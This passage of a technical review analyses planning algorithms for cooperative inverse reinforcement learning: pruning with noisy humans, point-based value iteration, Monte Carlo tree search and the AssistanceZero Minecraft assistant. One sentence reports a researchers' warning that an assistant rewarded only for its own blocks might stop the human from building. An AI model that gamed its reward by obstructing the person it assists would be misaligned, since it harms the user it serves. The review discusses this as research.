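No exact planner can keep trillions of plans, so after each backup the algorithm of Malik and colleagues prunes plans that can never be the best choice. Their pseudocode does not specify the test, but *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs* describes two standard ones. The quick test removes a plan if some other single plan is at least as good in every state. The more thorough test uses linear programming to remove any plan that is not needed at any belief, even if different plans beat it at different beliefs.

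*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) gives the usual justification for the quick test, that a plan beaten in every state will never contribute to the best value, now or in later iterations. This holds for a rational human, because replacing a follow-up plan with one that is at least as good in every state never lowers any of her Q-values, and so never lowers their maximum.

A Boltzmann-rational human's average can fall. No published paper appears to examine how this affects pruning in CIRL games, so the counterexamples and the bound below are new derivations from the published formulas, and nobody has reviewed them.

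Suppose the human is about to add an ingredient, and bread is the right one. If she adds bread, the meal will be worth 1 under either of the robot's two follow-up plans. If she adds tomatoes by mistake, one plan salvages a meal worth 0.5, and the other gives up, which is worth 0. The salvage plan is therefore at least as good in every state, and either pruning test removes the plan that gives up.

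| Robot's plan after tomatoes | Her Q-values (bread, tomatoes) | Chance of a mistake at β = 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | (1, 0) | 0.7% | 0.993 |
| Salvage | (1, 0.5) | 7.6% | 0.962 |

The planner has discarded the better plan. Salvaging reduces the loss from each mistake but makes mistakes about eleven times as likely, because a Boltzmann-rational human is more careful when more is at stake. The value would be the same before discounting in any game that contained this choice. A rational human would add bread in both cases, so pruning would lose nothing.

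Calculus shows when this happens. If V is the human's average value and she takes action i with probability π(i), then raising the Q-value of that action changes V at the rate

π(i) × [1 + β × (Q(i) − V)].

Raising Q(i) lowers the average when Q(i) is more than 1/β below it. At β = 5, that threshold is 0.2. In the kitchen, all values lie between 0 and 1, so no option can be more than 1 below the average, and the quick test is safe for any β up to 1. Malik and colleagues used both β = 1 and β = 5 in a follow-up experiment with noisy humans, so the quick test would have been safe at β = 1 but possibly unsafe at β = 5.

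The loss from the quick test is also bounded. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses a standard identity which implies that the average value of a Boltzmann choice among n actions is at most ln(n)/β below the value of the best action. Replacing a discarded plan with one that beats it everywhere never lowers the best Q-value, so the quick test can reduce the value by at most ln(n)/β for each human decision, before discounting, and by at most γ/(1 − γ) × ln(n)/β over a game of any length. The loss disappears as β grows, which agrees with Theorem 1. With four actions and β = 5, the bound is 0.28 per decision, which is large in a game whose best possible value is about 0.9. The actual loss in the salvage example is 0.03.

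The linear-programming test can also go wrong where raising a Q-value would help. Suppose the two dishes are equally likely, and the human can choose an action that leads to one of three follow-up plans or make a mistake worth 0. The plans are worth (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.749, 0.749) for the two dishes. At every belief, one of the first two is worth at least 0.75, so the test removes the third. This does no harm if the human is rational, but with β = 5, either of the first two plans earns about 0.728 on average and the third earns about 0.732. The test assumes a plan's value is a weighted average of its entries, but here the chance that she reaches the plan also depends on those entries.

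The discarded plan in the salvage example would be useful in practice only if the robot could commit to it. Giving up after a mistake helps only because the human expects it. Once she has added tomatoes, the robot would do better to salvage what it can. The algorithm of Malik and colleagues returns only the robot's first action, so a robot that ran it again at the next step would salvage the meal. A human who knew this would make more mistakes from the start. For such a robot, pruning loses nothing in this example, because the robot would never have carried out the discarded plan.

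Emmons and colleagues found a related effect in their partially observable games. An assistant may do best by withholding information from a Boltzmann-rational human, because full information can make her decision harder and cause her to make more errors. In both cases the robot makes her situation worse in some way so that she chooses better.

Changing how the planner values her choice is one way to make the quick test safe. Pitis studies the log-sum-exp value, (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q), which never falls when an option improves. It includes a bonus for having several good options, equal to the entropy of her choice divided by β. In the salvage example, this bonus makes the value rise from 1.001 to 1.016. Pitis proposes the log-sum-exp value as a principle for agents that value their own ability to choose. A robot planning with it would prefer to salvage, even though the human would get a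 slightly worse meal on average.

Finding an exactly optimal plan for the original objective may be computationally hard. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that, in games where players have hidden information, computing the best strategy is NP-hard against a player who chooses better actions with higher probability but sometimes chooses worse ones. The result covers zero-sum games with Boltzmann-style choices and games with arbitrary rewards for each player. It leaves open whether the problem is easier when the players share a reward, as in CIRL.

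## Approximate planning with belief points and tree search

Exact planning soon becomes impractical as ingredients are added to a kitchen task, because each new human action multiplies the number of plans. Approximate planners accept some error to avoid this growth. They can round the robot's belief to a point on a grid, plan only for selected beliefs, or sample possible futures instead of listing them all.

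### Rounding the belief to a grid

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) works directly with the robot's belief b instead of conditional plans. In its version of the game, the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own and can infer what the robot believes. Four equations define the solution.

1. The human is Boltzmann-rational: π(aᴴ | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).
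2. The pragmatic robot updates its belief using that same policy: b′(θ) ∝ π(aᴴ | θ) × b(θ).
3. The robot picks the aᴿ that maximizes Σ b(θ) × π(aᴴ | θ) × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), summed over her goals and actions.
4. The Q-value is the reward now plus the discounted future: Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, b′, next actions; θ)].

These equations are circular because the human's policy depends on the Q-values, which depend on the robot's next belief, which depends on her policy. The planner works backwards from the end, and at each step it has to find a policy and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

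There may be several such pairs, like the two conventions in the kitchen. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human wants either a red or a blue object and can press a red or a blue button. Either pairing of buttons and objects works. The equations also have a useless solution, in which she presses at random and the robot always fetches the blue object. Neither player can do better by changing alone, but if she is equally likely to want either object, they succeed only half the time. A planner that accepts any consistent solution could return this one. The exact method avoids the problem by comparing whole conditional plans.

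The grid introduces a further error. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but the planner stores Q-values only at grid points, so it has to round other beliefs to a grid point or interpolate between points. With probabilities in steps of one tenth, the grid has 11 points for two recipes, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. The planner needs a full grid for every state of the counter.

The test domain, ChefWorld, has spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, and salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In the two-recipe scenario that Fisac and colleagues solved on a grid, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had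 wanted salad, so it makes soup, while a literal robot that sees the same actions fails.

For four recipes, Fisac and colleagues switched to a modified form of POMDP value iteration, so the results below do not test the grid. These results show the probability of cooking the right dish when the robot initially considers all four recipes equally likely.

| Human's behaviour | Standard IRL | Cooperative solution |
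|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the human is less than three times as likely to choose an action worth 1 as one worth 0, so neither approach can do well. Between the two columns, the human starts teaching and the robot starts expecting it, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributes.

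### Planning for selected beliefs

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) uses alpha-vectors, as the exact method does, but keeps only the best one at each belief in a chosen set, B. In Pineau and colleagues' version for ordinary POMDPs, there are never more vectors than belief points, and each backup takes polynomial time. Much of the reduction in computation comes from choosing the robot's follow-up to each observation separately.

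Malik and colleagues adapted PBVI to CIRL games by computing the human's response inside the backup, as in their exact update. At each belief point, the planner tries each robot action with follow-ups from the stored vectors, computes the human's Q-values and action probabilities for each recipe, and keeps the vector with the highest average value.

The follow-ups now interact. If the robot responds better to tomatoes, the human becomes more likely to add tomatoes, which changes how often she adds bread. To find the best combination, a planner may have to compare them all. With ten stored vectors and four human actions, there are 10,000 combinations for each robot action, compared with 40 separate checks in an ordinary POMDP.

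The backup formula printed in the paper omits this interaction. It selects each follow-up separately and computes the human's probabilities as if the robot would use that follow-up whatever she did. In the two-dish kitchen with two steps left, β = 5 and every final robot action available as a follow-up, the formula values "add meat" at about 1.10 at even odds, although the total reward cannot exceed 1. For a human who wants a sandwich, it gives probabilities of 0.97 for adding bread and 0.50 for waiting, which sum to more than 1. The paper's pseudocode bases her Q-values on the robot's separate response to each action, and none of the reported PBVI values is impossibly high, so the mistake is probably confined to the printed formula.

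The planner must also choose its belief points. Pineau and colleagues report that random points work reasonably well in problems with fewer than about 20 states but poorly in those with more than 100, where no reasonable number of random points covers the range of possible beliefs well. Malik and colleagues instead simulate forward from the initial belief. For each existing point and each robot action, they draw a recipe from the belief, draw an action from the human's policy, and update the belief with Bayes' rule. They add the resulting belief farthest from the existing points, and repeat until the plan reaches a target value.

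### How loose the error bound is

Theorem 3 of the same paper states that the error of adapted PBVI is at most

(Rmax − Rmin) × ε_B / (1 − γ)²,

where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. The quantity ε_B is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to its nearest point in B, measured by adding up the differences between the two beliefs' probabilities.

The argument comes from Pineau and colleagues. At a belief without its own point, the planner uses the vector from the nearest point. That vector was the best one at that point, so the distance between the two beliefs limits how much value it can lose. The loss in one backup is at most ε_B times the largest possible gap between vector entries, (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ). Summing the discounted losses over all backups gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

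In the kitchen, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, so the bound is 400 × ε_B. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 at every belief, ε_B must be no more than 0.00025. With two recipes, this takes 4,000 evenly spaced points for each state of the counter, and with four it takes at least 25 billion.

The bound is this loose partly because it allows for a game of any length with a reward at every step. In the kitchen, the total reward is at most 1. Over two steps, the same argument gives a bound of 1.95 × ε_B, and 20 belief points are enough for two recipes. Many beliefs are also unreachable. If a rational human breaks ties in a fixed way, each of her actions either rules out a recipe or leaves its relative odds unchanged. Starting from even odds, the robot can hold only 3 different beliefs with two recipes and 15 with four. With a belief point at each of them, ε_B = 0.

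The proof seems to have a gap for noisy humans. It requires each backup to be a contraction, meaning the backup must shrink the difference between any two value functions by at least a factor of γ. This holds for a rational human because the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP. For a Boltzmann-rational human, the proof treats the follow-up vectors as a fixed part of the state, but the approximate and exact planners have different follow-ups, and the human behaves differently in response. Asadi and Littman give an example in which repeated Boltzmann backups have two stable solutions, but a contraction can have only one.

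Malik and colleagues gave standard and adapted PBVI one hour each. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025. With five, standard PBVI returned a plan worth 0, while the adapted version reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven. If there were two recipes, a robot that ignored the human and always helped with the same dish could have earned about 0.45, so the standard planner had probably not searched far enough to find any reward. In a separate four-recipe test, the adapted version reached 0.679 and the standard one 0.451, roughly three quarters and one half of 0.9025.

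### Sampling futures

PBVI prepares a policy in advance for many beliefs. An online planner considers only the robot's current belief, chooses one action, and plans again after seeing what happens. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, an online planner that needs only a simulator of the problem. It never lists all the states, and they ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

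POMCP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible histories and estimates the value of each branch by averaging simulated results. If POMCP is applied directly to a CIRL game, it has to try every combination of a robot action and a decision rule for the human. Malik and colleagues' version tries only the robot's actions and keeps a running estimate of the human's Q-values for each θ.

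1. Draw a recipe from the robot's current belief, for example soup.
2. Choose the robot action with the highest V + c × √(ln N / n), where V is the average result of that action so far, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the planner has tried the action, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
3. Choose the human's action in the same way, using only results from earlier simulations in which she wanted soup. A model of a noisy human can replace the strict maximum.
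4. Update the counter and repeat from step 2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the game with random actions by both players.
5. Update the averages and visit counts along the path with the discounted reward, and record at each point which recipe the simulation used.

Suppose the robot has added meat, and 100 simulations in which the human wants soup have passed through this point. The human added bread in 50 of them, earning 0.50 on average, and tomatoes in 20, earning 0.45. With c = 1, bread scores 0.80 and tomatoes 0.93, so she adds tomatoes this time. If the players finish the soup one step later, they earn 0.9025, and the average for tomatoes rises to 0.47. The averages for a human who wants a sandwich do not change.

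After the last simulation, the robot takes its best action and watches what the real human does. It then moves to the matching branch, where the recorded recipes serve as its new belief. If she does something that no simulation included, the robot has no recorded recipes to use and must form its belief another way.

Keeping separate averages also divides up the data. Out of 30,000 simulations, each of four equally likely recipes gets about 7,500. With 1,000 equally likely recipes, each would get about 30, which would have to cover everything the human might do.

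### What the convergence theorem guarantees

According to Malik and colleagues' Theorem 4, the estimated value at any point in the tree converges in probability to the optimal value as the number of visits, N, grows without limit, given suitable exploration. The average error shrinks in proportion to log(N)/N.

The theorem doesn't determine how good the robot's action will be after 30,000 simulations, because it multiplies log(N)/N, which is then about 0.0003, by an unspecified constant. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) warn in *DESPOT* that POMCP can be too greedy. After some unlucky early results it may neglect a good action for a very long time, and its worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…exp(1)…)).

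The proof also relies on a result by Silver and Veness, whose method uses UCT, an older tree-search algorithm. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the original convergence proof for UCT is incomplete. It assumes a kind of independence that tree search lacks, because the results at each point depend on choices that are still changing further down the tree. They replaced UCT's logarithmic bonus with one proportional to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2) and proved that the sampling error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that this work covers problems with deterministic transitions and that later work extends it to random transitions.

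Kong and Indelman (2026) use a similar bonus to build Corrected-POMCP in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*. For POMDPs with finitely many possible observations, they bound the probability of an error of any given size after any number of simulations. The constants in the bound depend on the problem, including its depth and the gap between the best action and the next best.

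Even this result doesn't directly cover the planner adapted for CIRL games, where the observations are the human's actions and her simulated policy changes as her Q-value estimates improve. Malik and colleagues argue that these estimates eventually converge, after which the problem is an ordinary POMDP. But which POMDP it is depends on the convention the players settle on, and the proof does not rule out a poor convention, such as the one in which the robot ignores the buttons and the human presses them at random.

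### Results in the kitchen and on Mars

When each planner ran 30,000 simulations on a game with two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly with more than four ingredients. Malik and colleagues also tested FV-POMCP, a tree search for teams whose members can see each other's actions. It did better, but its results varied widely. Only the adapted planner solved the game with six or seven ingredients.

The averages with four ingredients and four recipes were closer.

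| Planner | Value after 30,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Standard POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, a single run of the adapted planner could easily do worse than an average run of either of the other planners. Its better average is still expected, because it has only five robot actions to compare. The coordinator has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 possible first actions, so standard POMCP can try each one fewer than ten times.

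These 30,000 "samples" are simulated play inside the planner and cost the human nothing.

The other test adapts RockSample, a standard POMDP problem about a rover collecting rocks on Mars. A human and the rover take turns choosing the rover's moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four rocks. Only the human knows how much each type of rock is worth. On its turn, the rover can wait or take up to a set number of steps, while the human must take all of her steps.

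When the rover could take more than one step per turn, POMCP and FV-POMCP used up 16 gigabytes of memory almost immediately. The adapted planner handled two steps per turn for each player within two hours. Malik and colleagues say it found the optimal policy, although tree search alone does not prove that a policy is optimal. Two hours is also a long time for a robot that has to plan while working with a person.

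### Later solvers

Malik and colleagues expected their update to carry over easily to newer solvers such as SARSOP and DESPOT. SARSOP is a descendant of PBVI that concentrates on beliefs good policies are likely to reach, and DESPOT is a tree search related to POMCP. Methods for mixed-observability problems could also help. In the two-recipe kitchen, these methods would store two probabilities for each belief instead of two for every possible state of the counter.

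DESPOT draws K random scenarios in advance and searches only the histories that arise in them. For a ten-step search with four actions per player, a full tree has about 1.1 trillion nodes at its deepest level. Ye and colleagues found K = 500 sufficient for some large problems, and with that K, DESPOT's tree has at most about 520 million nodes at that level. They also prove that a fairly small K is enough when some simple policy is nearly optimal, though K may have to be exponentially large in the worst case.

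Adapting DESPOT to a CIRL game may be harder than Malik and colleagues suggest. Each DESPOT scenario fixes the random events in advance, so a given sequence of robot actions always leads to the same outcome. But the human's response depends on what the robot plans to do next, so a scenario cannot fix that response until the planner has chosen the robot's plan. DESPOT would work unchanged if the human's policy were fixed.

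No test of SARSOP or DESPOT on a full CIRL game seems to have been published since 2018. In related work, Laidlaw and colleagues used a tree search similar to POMCP in their Minecraft assistant, but with a learned model. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) studies a repair task with 2,304 states, in which the robot starts with even odds on which of two devices the human prefers to fix first. The human and the robot each see only part of the world, so the modified Bellman update would not apply.

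Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid planning over beliefs by assuming that one human action will reveal the goal. Their algorithm goes once through four levels of reasoning, from a human who ignores the robot up to a robot that expects to be taught. Once the planner has the values for a fully informed team, the remaining work is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|, which is 160 for ten goals and four actions per player.

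The result is optimal if no two goals share a best action and signalling does not reduce the team's reward. If either condition fails, the algorithm reports this instead of returning a plan. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so a human with four actions can signal at most four goals this way. The only test was a block-building task with two goals.

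## Learned planners for very large sets of goals

The planners described so far all store a value for every possible reward parameter, such as an entry in each alpha-vector or a separate running average in the search tree. This is practical with ten recipes, but not when the human wants a particular building. A building has hundreds of parts with several options for each, so there are too many possible buildings to store a value for every one.

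Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft assistant for this case. A house in their game occupies up to 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. There are 10⁵⁷⁶ ways to fill that space, and they put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰. If the adapted POMCP planner drew random houses from such a set, 30,000 simulations would almost never include the same house twice, so its average for each house would come from a single simulation. Listing only houses that people have already built would not help either, because a new user wants a new house. Once she places a block that no house on the list contains, Bayes' rule eliminates every candidate.

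### Two earlier attempts

A neural network can avoid listing every possible goal by turning a history of actions directly into the next action. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two such networks together, one playing the human and the other the assistant. The networks had ten steps to collect objects on a 5-by-5 grid. One kind of object was worth +1 and the other −1, and only the network playing the human could see which was which. When that network received a penalty of 0.4 for every move, the assistant learned to infer the right kind from its partner's movements or stillness. The pair scored 3.6 points per game on average, 3.2 of which came through the assistant. A network that played alone under the same penalty scored 1.2.

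Ten people then played with the trained assistants. They averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 without, while the assistants' original partners had scored 4.6 in the same game. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind throughout. Without those games the average was 4.7, so the assistants coordinated well with people when they identified the right kind. Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to co-adaptation, meaning that each pair of networks had developed its own habits. In another of their experiments, the two players in a pair tended to open in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between training runs. This is the same problem of two equally good conventions as in the kitchen example, except that it arose in training rather than by design.

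*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) keeps the explicit list of goals but lets the human speak. The assistant assumes that she plans for both players and then puts part of her plan into words. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the probabilities of her action and her words under that goal, using a language model to estimate the probability of the words. If she asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, the assistant can infer which one she means from where she seems to be going.

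The assistant must leave its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, after standing still, it might conclude that she wants something she can get without help. It also chooses each action as though it will know her goal by the next step, so it never acts just to learn more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their assistant was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. But it still checks every goal one by one, and one of its two test domains had only four goals.

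### The building game

Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. At each step a player can wait, move, break a block or place a block of any type. The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant does not. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. Placing and breaking account for only about 12,100, so their figure seems to include handing blocks to the other player, an action from a version of the game they did not use in the experiments. Most actions are invalid at any given moment because players can only reach nearby blocks.

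The reward comes from the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal θ:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. A correct action brings the house one step closer and earns +1, and an incorrect one earns −1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would punish correct building, but the accompanying text gives the signs used here.)

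The goals are houses that people built in an earlier study. The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ is the number of possible blueprints, but these houses have walls, floors and roofs in familiar places. Without such regularities, no assistant could predict the rest of a house from a few of its blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues used separate houses for training and testing.

### Why trial and error fails

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP, and tried to solve the POMDP with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This standard reinforcement-learning algorithm plays many games and makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but built almost nothing when it could not.

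They think the reward is too noisy for PPO to learn from. The assistant shares the reward with the human, so much of it depends on what the human does. Even a sensible guess about the next block will sometimes be wrong and lose a point, and an episode can last 1,500 steps, which makes it hard to tell which action caused which reward. A block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so building increases the reward only if the assistant is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant is right far less often, so PPO first learns that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, and the assistant learns to do nothing before it has learned to predict anything.

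Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself helped a little, as did an extra training term that encouraged it to place the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

They also tried training PPO to predict the house as a side task. Adding this task to the best version reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 7.2% to 2.8%. This suggests that learning to predict from a noisy reward was not PPO's only difficulty, and that a good prediction is of little use to an assistant that can't plan with it.

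### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero adds such planning. It extends AlphaZero, which plays games such as Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to look ahead. An assistant's search also requires predicting what the human will do next and which blocks will earn a reward, so AssistanceZero trains its network to make both predictions.

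The network takes the history of play as input and has four outputs, or "heads." As in AlphaZero, a policy head suggests actions and a value head estimates future reward. A third head gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house, and a fourth gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

The predicted house replaces the belief. The network never applies Bayes' rule, but training moves its predictions towards the same probabilities. Suppose it trained on simulated meals from the two-dish kitchen, in which the robot starts with meat and a human who plans as though she were alone adds bread. Three fifths of those meals would be sandwiches. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct dish, and the average penalty is lowest when the network gives sandwiches a probability of 0.6, the same as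 Bayes' rule gives. For a house, the network outputs about 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

Separate probabilities for each position cannot represent dependence between positions, such as a roof that is either all stone or all wood. This limitation does not matter here because the edit distance is a sum over positions, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that position. If the goal gave reward only when the parts matched, the planner would need joint probabilities across positions.

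To choose an action, the planner repeats the following steps, 100 times per action during training and 20 times in the tests.

1. Pick the assistant action with the highest Q + c × π × √N / (1 + n). Q is the action's average result so far, π is its probability under the policy head, N and n count visits to this point and tries of the action, and c is a constant.
2. Draw the human's action from the network's prediction.
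3. Update the blocks and estimate the reward from the predicted house.
4. Repeat until the simulated history is new to the tree, then run the network on it and use its value estimate in place of playing the game to the end.
5. Update the averages along the path.

Adapted POMCP samples a recipe, then simulates a human who wants it. AssistanceZero samples the human's action, then predicts the house again given that action, without ever sampling a whole house. If the predictions were perfect, both methods would produce any given combination of goal and action with the same probability, since P(θ) × P(a | θ) = P(a) × P(θ | a).

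When the planner estimates rewards, it should score the simulated human's block with the network's prediction made after she acts, and the assistant's block with the prediction made before. Suppose the network gives planks a probability of 0.3 at some position, and the human then places planks there. She knows the blueprint, so her action is strong evidence that planks are correct, and the later prediction takes this into account. The assistant's block provides no such evidence because the assistant chose it without knowing the blueprint. For that block, the earlier prediction is equally accurate on average and does not vary with the human action the planner sampled.

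Training alternates between playing games and adjusting the network to reduce the sum of five penalties. Two of the penalties use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

| Output | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | KL divergence from the search's choice of actions | 1 |
| Value | Squared error against the discounted reward that followed | 0.01 |
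| House | −log of the probability given to the true house | 3 |
| House | KL divergence from the prediction made when the game was played | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | −log of the probability given to the action she took | 1 |

The simulator stores the true house, so it can supply the answers during training. Laidlaw and colleagues added the second penalty on the house because the network tended to fit the latest houses in training and lose accuracy on earlier ones. In a smaller test, removing this penalty lowered the share that the assistant built from 25.2% to 18.1%, although the margins of error were about 5 percentage points.

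### What the assistant achieved in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant over 1,000 episodes on unfamiliar houses, with a human model that imitates recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
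| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search when tested | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the share of the house that the human model built itself fell by about a quarter, from 70.8% to 52.8%, but the number of actions it took fell by 21%. The human model may have spent some actions undoing the assistant's mistakes, or the assistant may have left it the parts that took more actions to build.

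The last row shows that the network doesn't need the search after training, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during the test. It could still come from extra computation during training. Based on the settings that Laidlaw and colleagues list, the PPO assistant trained for about 4.9 million steps of play and AssistanceZero for 8.2 million, with 100 simulated futures for each of AssistanceZero's actions, or roughly 800 million simulations in total. Nobody knows how PPO would have done with a similar amount of computation, though its tendency to settle on doing nothing suggests that more of the same training would not have been enough.

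The 27% share doesn't measure how much the assistant inferred about the particular house, because some jobs, such as digging the foundation, are much the same for any house. Its response to corrections is better evidence of inference. In one case it built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others.

### Choosing a human to practise with

All of this training depends on the simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of one. They trained two to earn as much reward as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO version includes a bonus for randomness that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three more use behaviour cloning, which learns from recordings to predict a person's next action. One learned from the nine episodes in which people built alone, one from the nine in which they had a human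 assistant, and one from all 18. The last three use piKL, which runs a tree search guided by one of the cloned policies, so that the model's actions advance the goal but stay close to what a person would do.

This table shows four of them. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to what a person actually did, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
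|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning, all episodes | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If these are natural logarithms, guessing at random among 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than random guessing because it often gave high probability to actions people didn't take. This raises doubts about the theory of CIRL games, which relies heavily on Boltzmann-rational humans, although Laidlaw and colleagues tried only one version of the model and a more random one might have scored better. The cloned models predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate over a long episode. The piKL model was slightly less accurate but built at close to human speed.

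Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL human models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximizing human models did worst. For the remaining experiments they used the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool does, and acted only when it was fairly sure. The second started from the first one's network and learned to imitate the human assistant in the recordings. The first built 2.3% of the house and the second 2.9%, compared with 26.0% for AssistanceZero, which cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. The second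 assistant had only nine episodes to learn from, so it is a rather weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but they left that method out of the comparison because it was hard to apply to the building game.

### Sixteen people in Minecraft

In the human study, 16 participants each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants to balance out the effect of learning. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

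| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Imitating assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections and said the imitating assistant was no help.

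The study is small, but it tests whether an assistant that practised with an artificial partner can understand a person, which Woodward and colleagues found difficult. It counts only the blocks placed and broken, leaving out walking around and waiting, which users might care about. The participants also knew their house well by the time the assistant helped them, whereas someone designing as she goes would change her mind and give less consistent evidence.

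### A best response, not a joint solution

AssistanceZero searches for a best response to one fixed human model, though Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as solving assistance games. The evidence that it finds a good response is experimental, and it has no error bound like the one for point-based value iteration. Even an exact best response could be much worse than the optimal joint policy, the standard Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use for their learning algorithms.

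Planned teaching may be missing here. When the piKL human searches for its next action, it assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it plans much like someone giving an isolated demonstration. Any teaching it does must come from habits in the nine recorded episodes with a human assistant. It cannot discover that it could show the assistant which roof to build by starting with an unusual block. Teaching removes all the robot's doubt in the two-dish kitchen, but nobody has measured how much it would help with building houses.

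Training the human model together with the assistant could produce such teaching, but it would bring back the private conventions that misled Woodward and colleagues' assistants. A model fitted to recordings at least starts from what people do. One could record people working with the finished assistant, fit a new human model to those recordings and retrain the assistant, which would capture some of the ways people adapt. However, each round would need new human data, and the process could still settle on a suboptimal pair of policies.

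Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human's policy depends only on the state and θ, whereas the corollary of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also includes the robot's belief. Leaving out that belief does less harm in the building game than it might elsewhere, because most signals there are placed or broken blocks, which stay visible, and the network's input also records which player last changed each position.

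The experiments do not follow the assumption, since the cloned humans have memory. Laidlaw and colleagues found that memory made the clones better at predicting people. Without it, cross-entropy on people building alone rose from 1.89 to 2.13. They suggest that memory also lets one model stand for several kinds of player, since it can infer from the first few minutes whether it is imitating a beginner or an expert. AssistanceZero needs only a human model it can simulate, so its results do not depend on the assumption. The assumption would mislead someone searching for an optimal joint policy, because the search would leave out humans who keep track of what the robot has learned.

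### Goals in words

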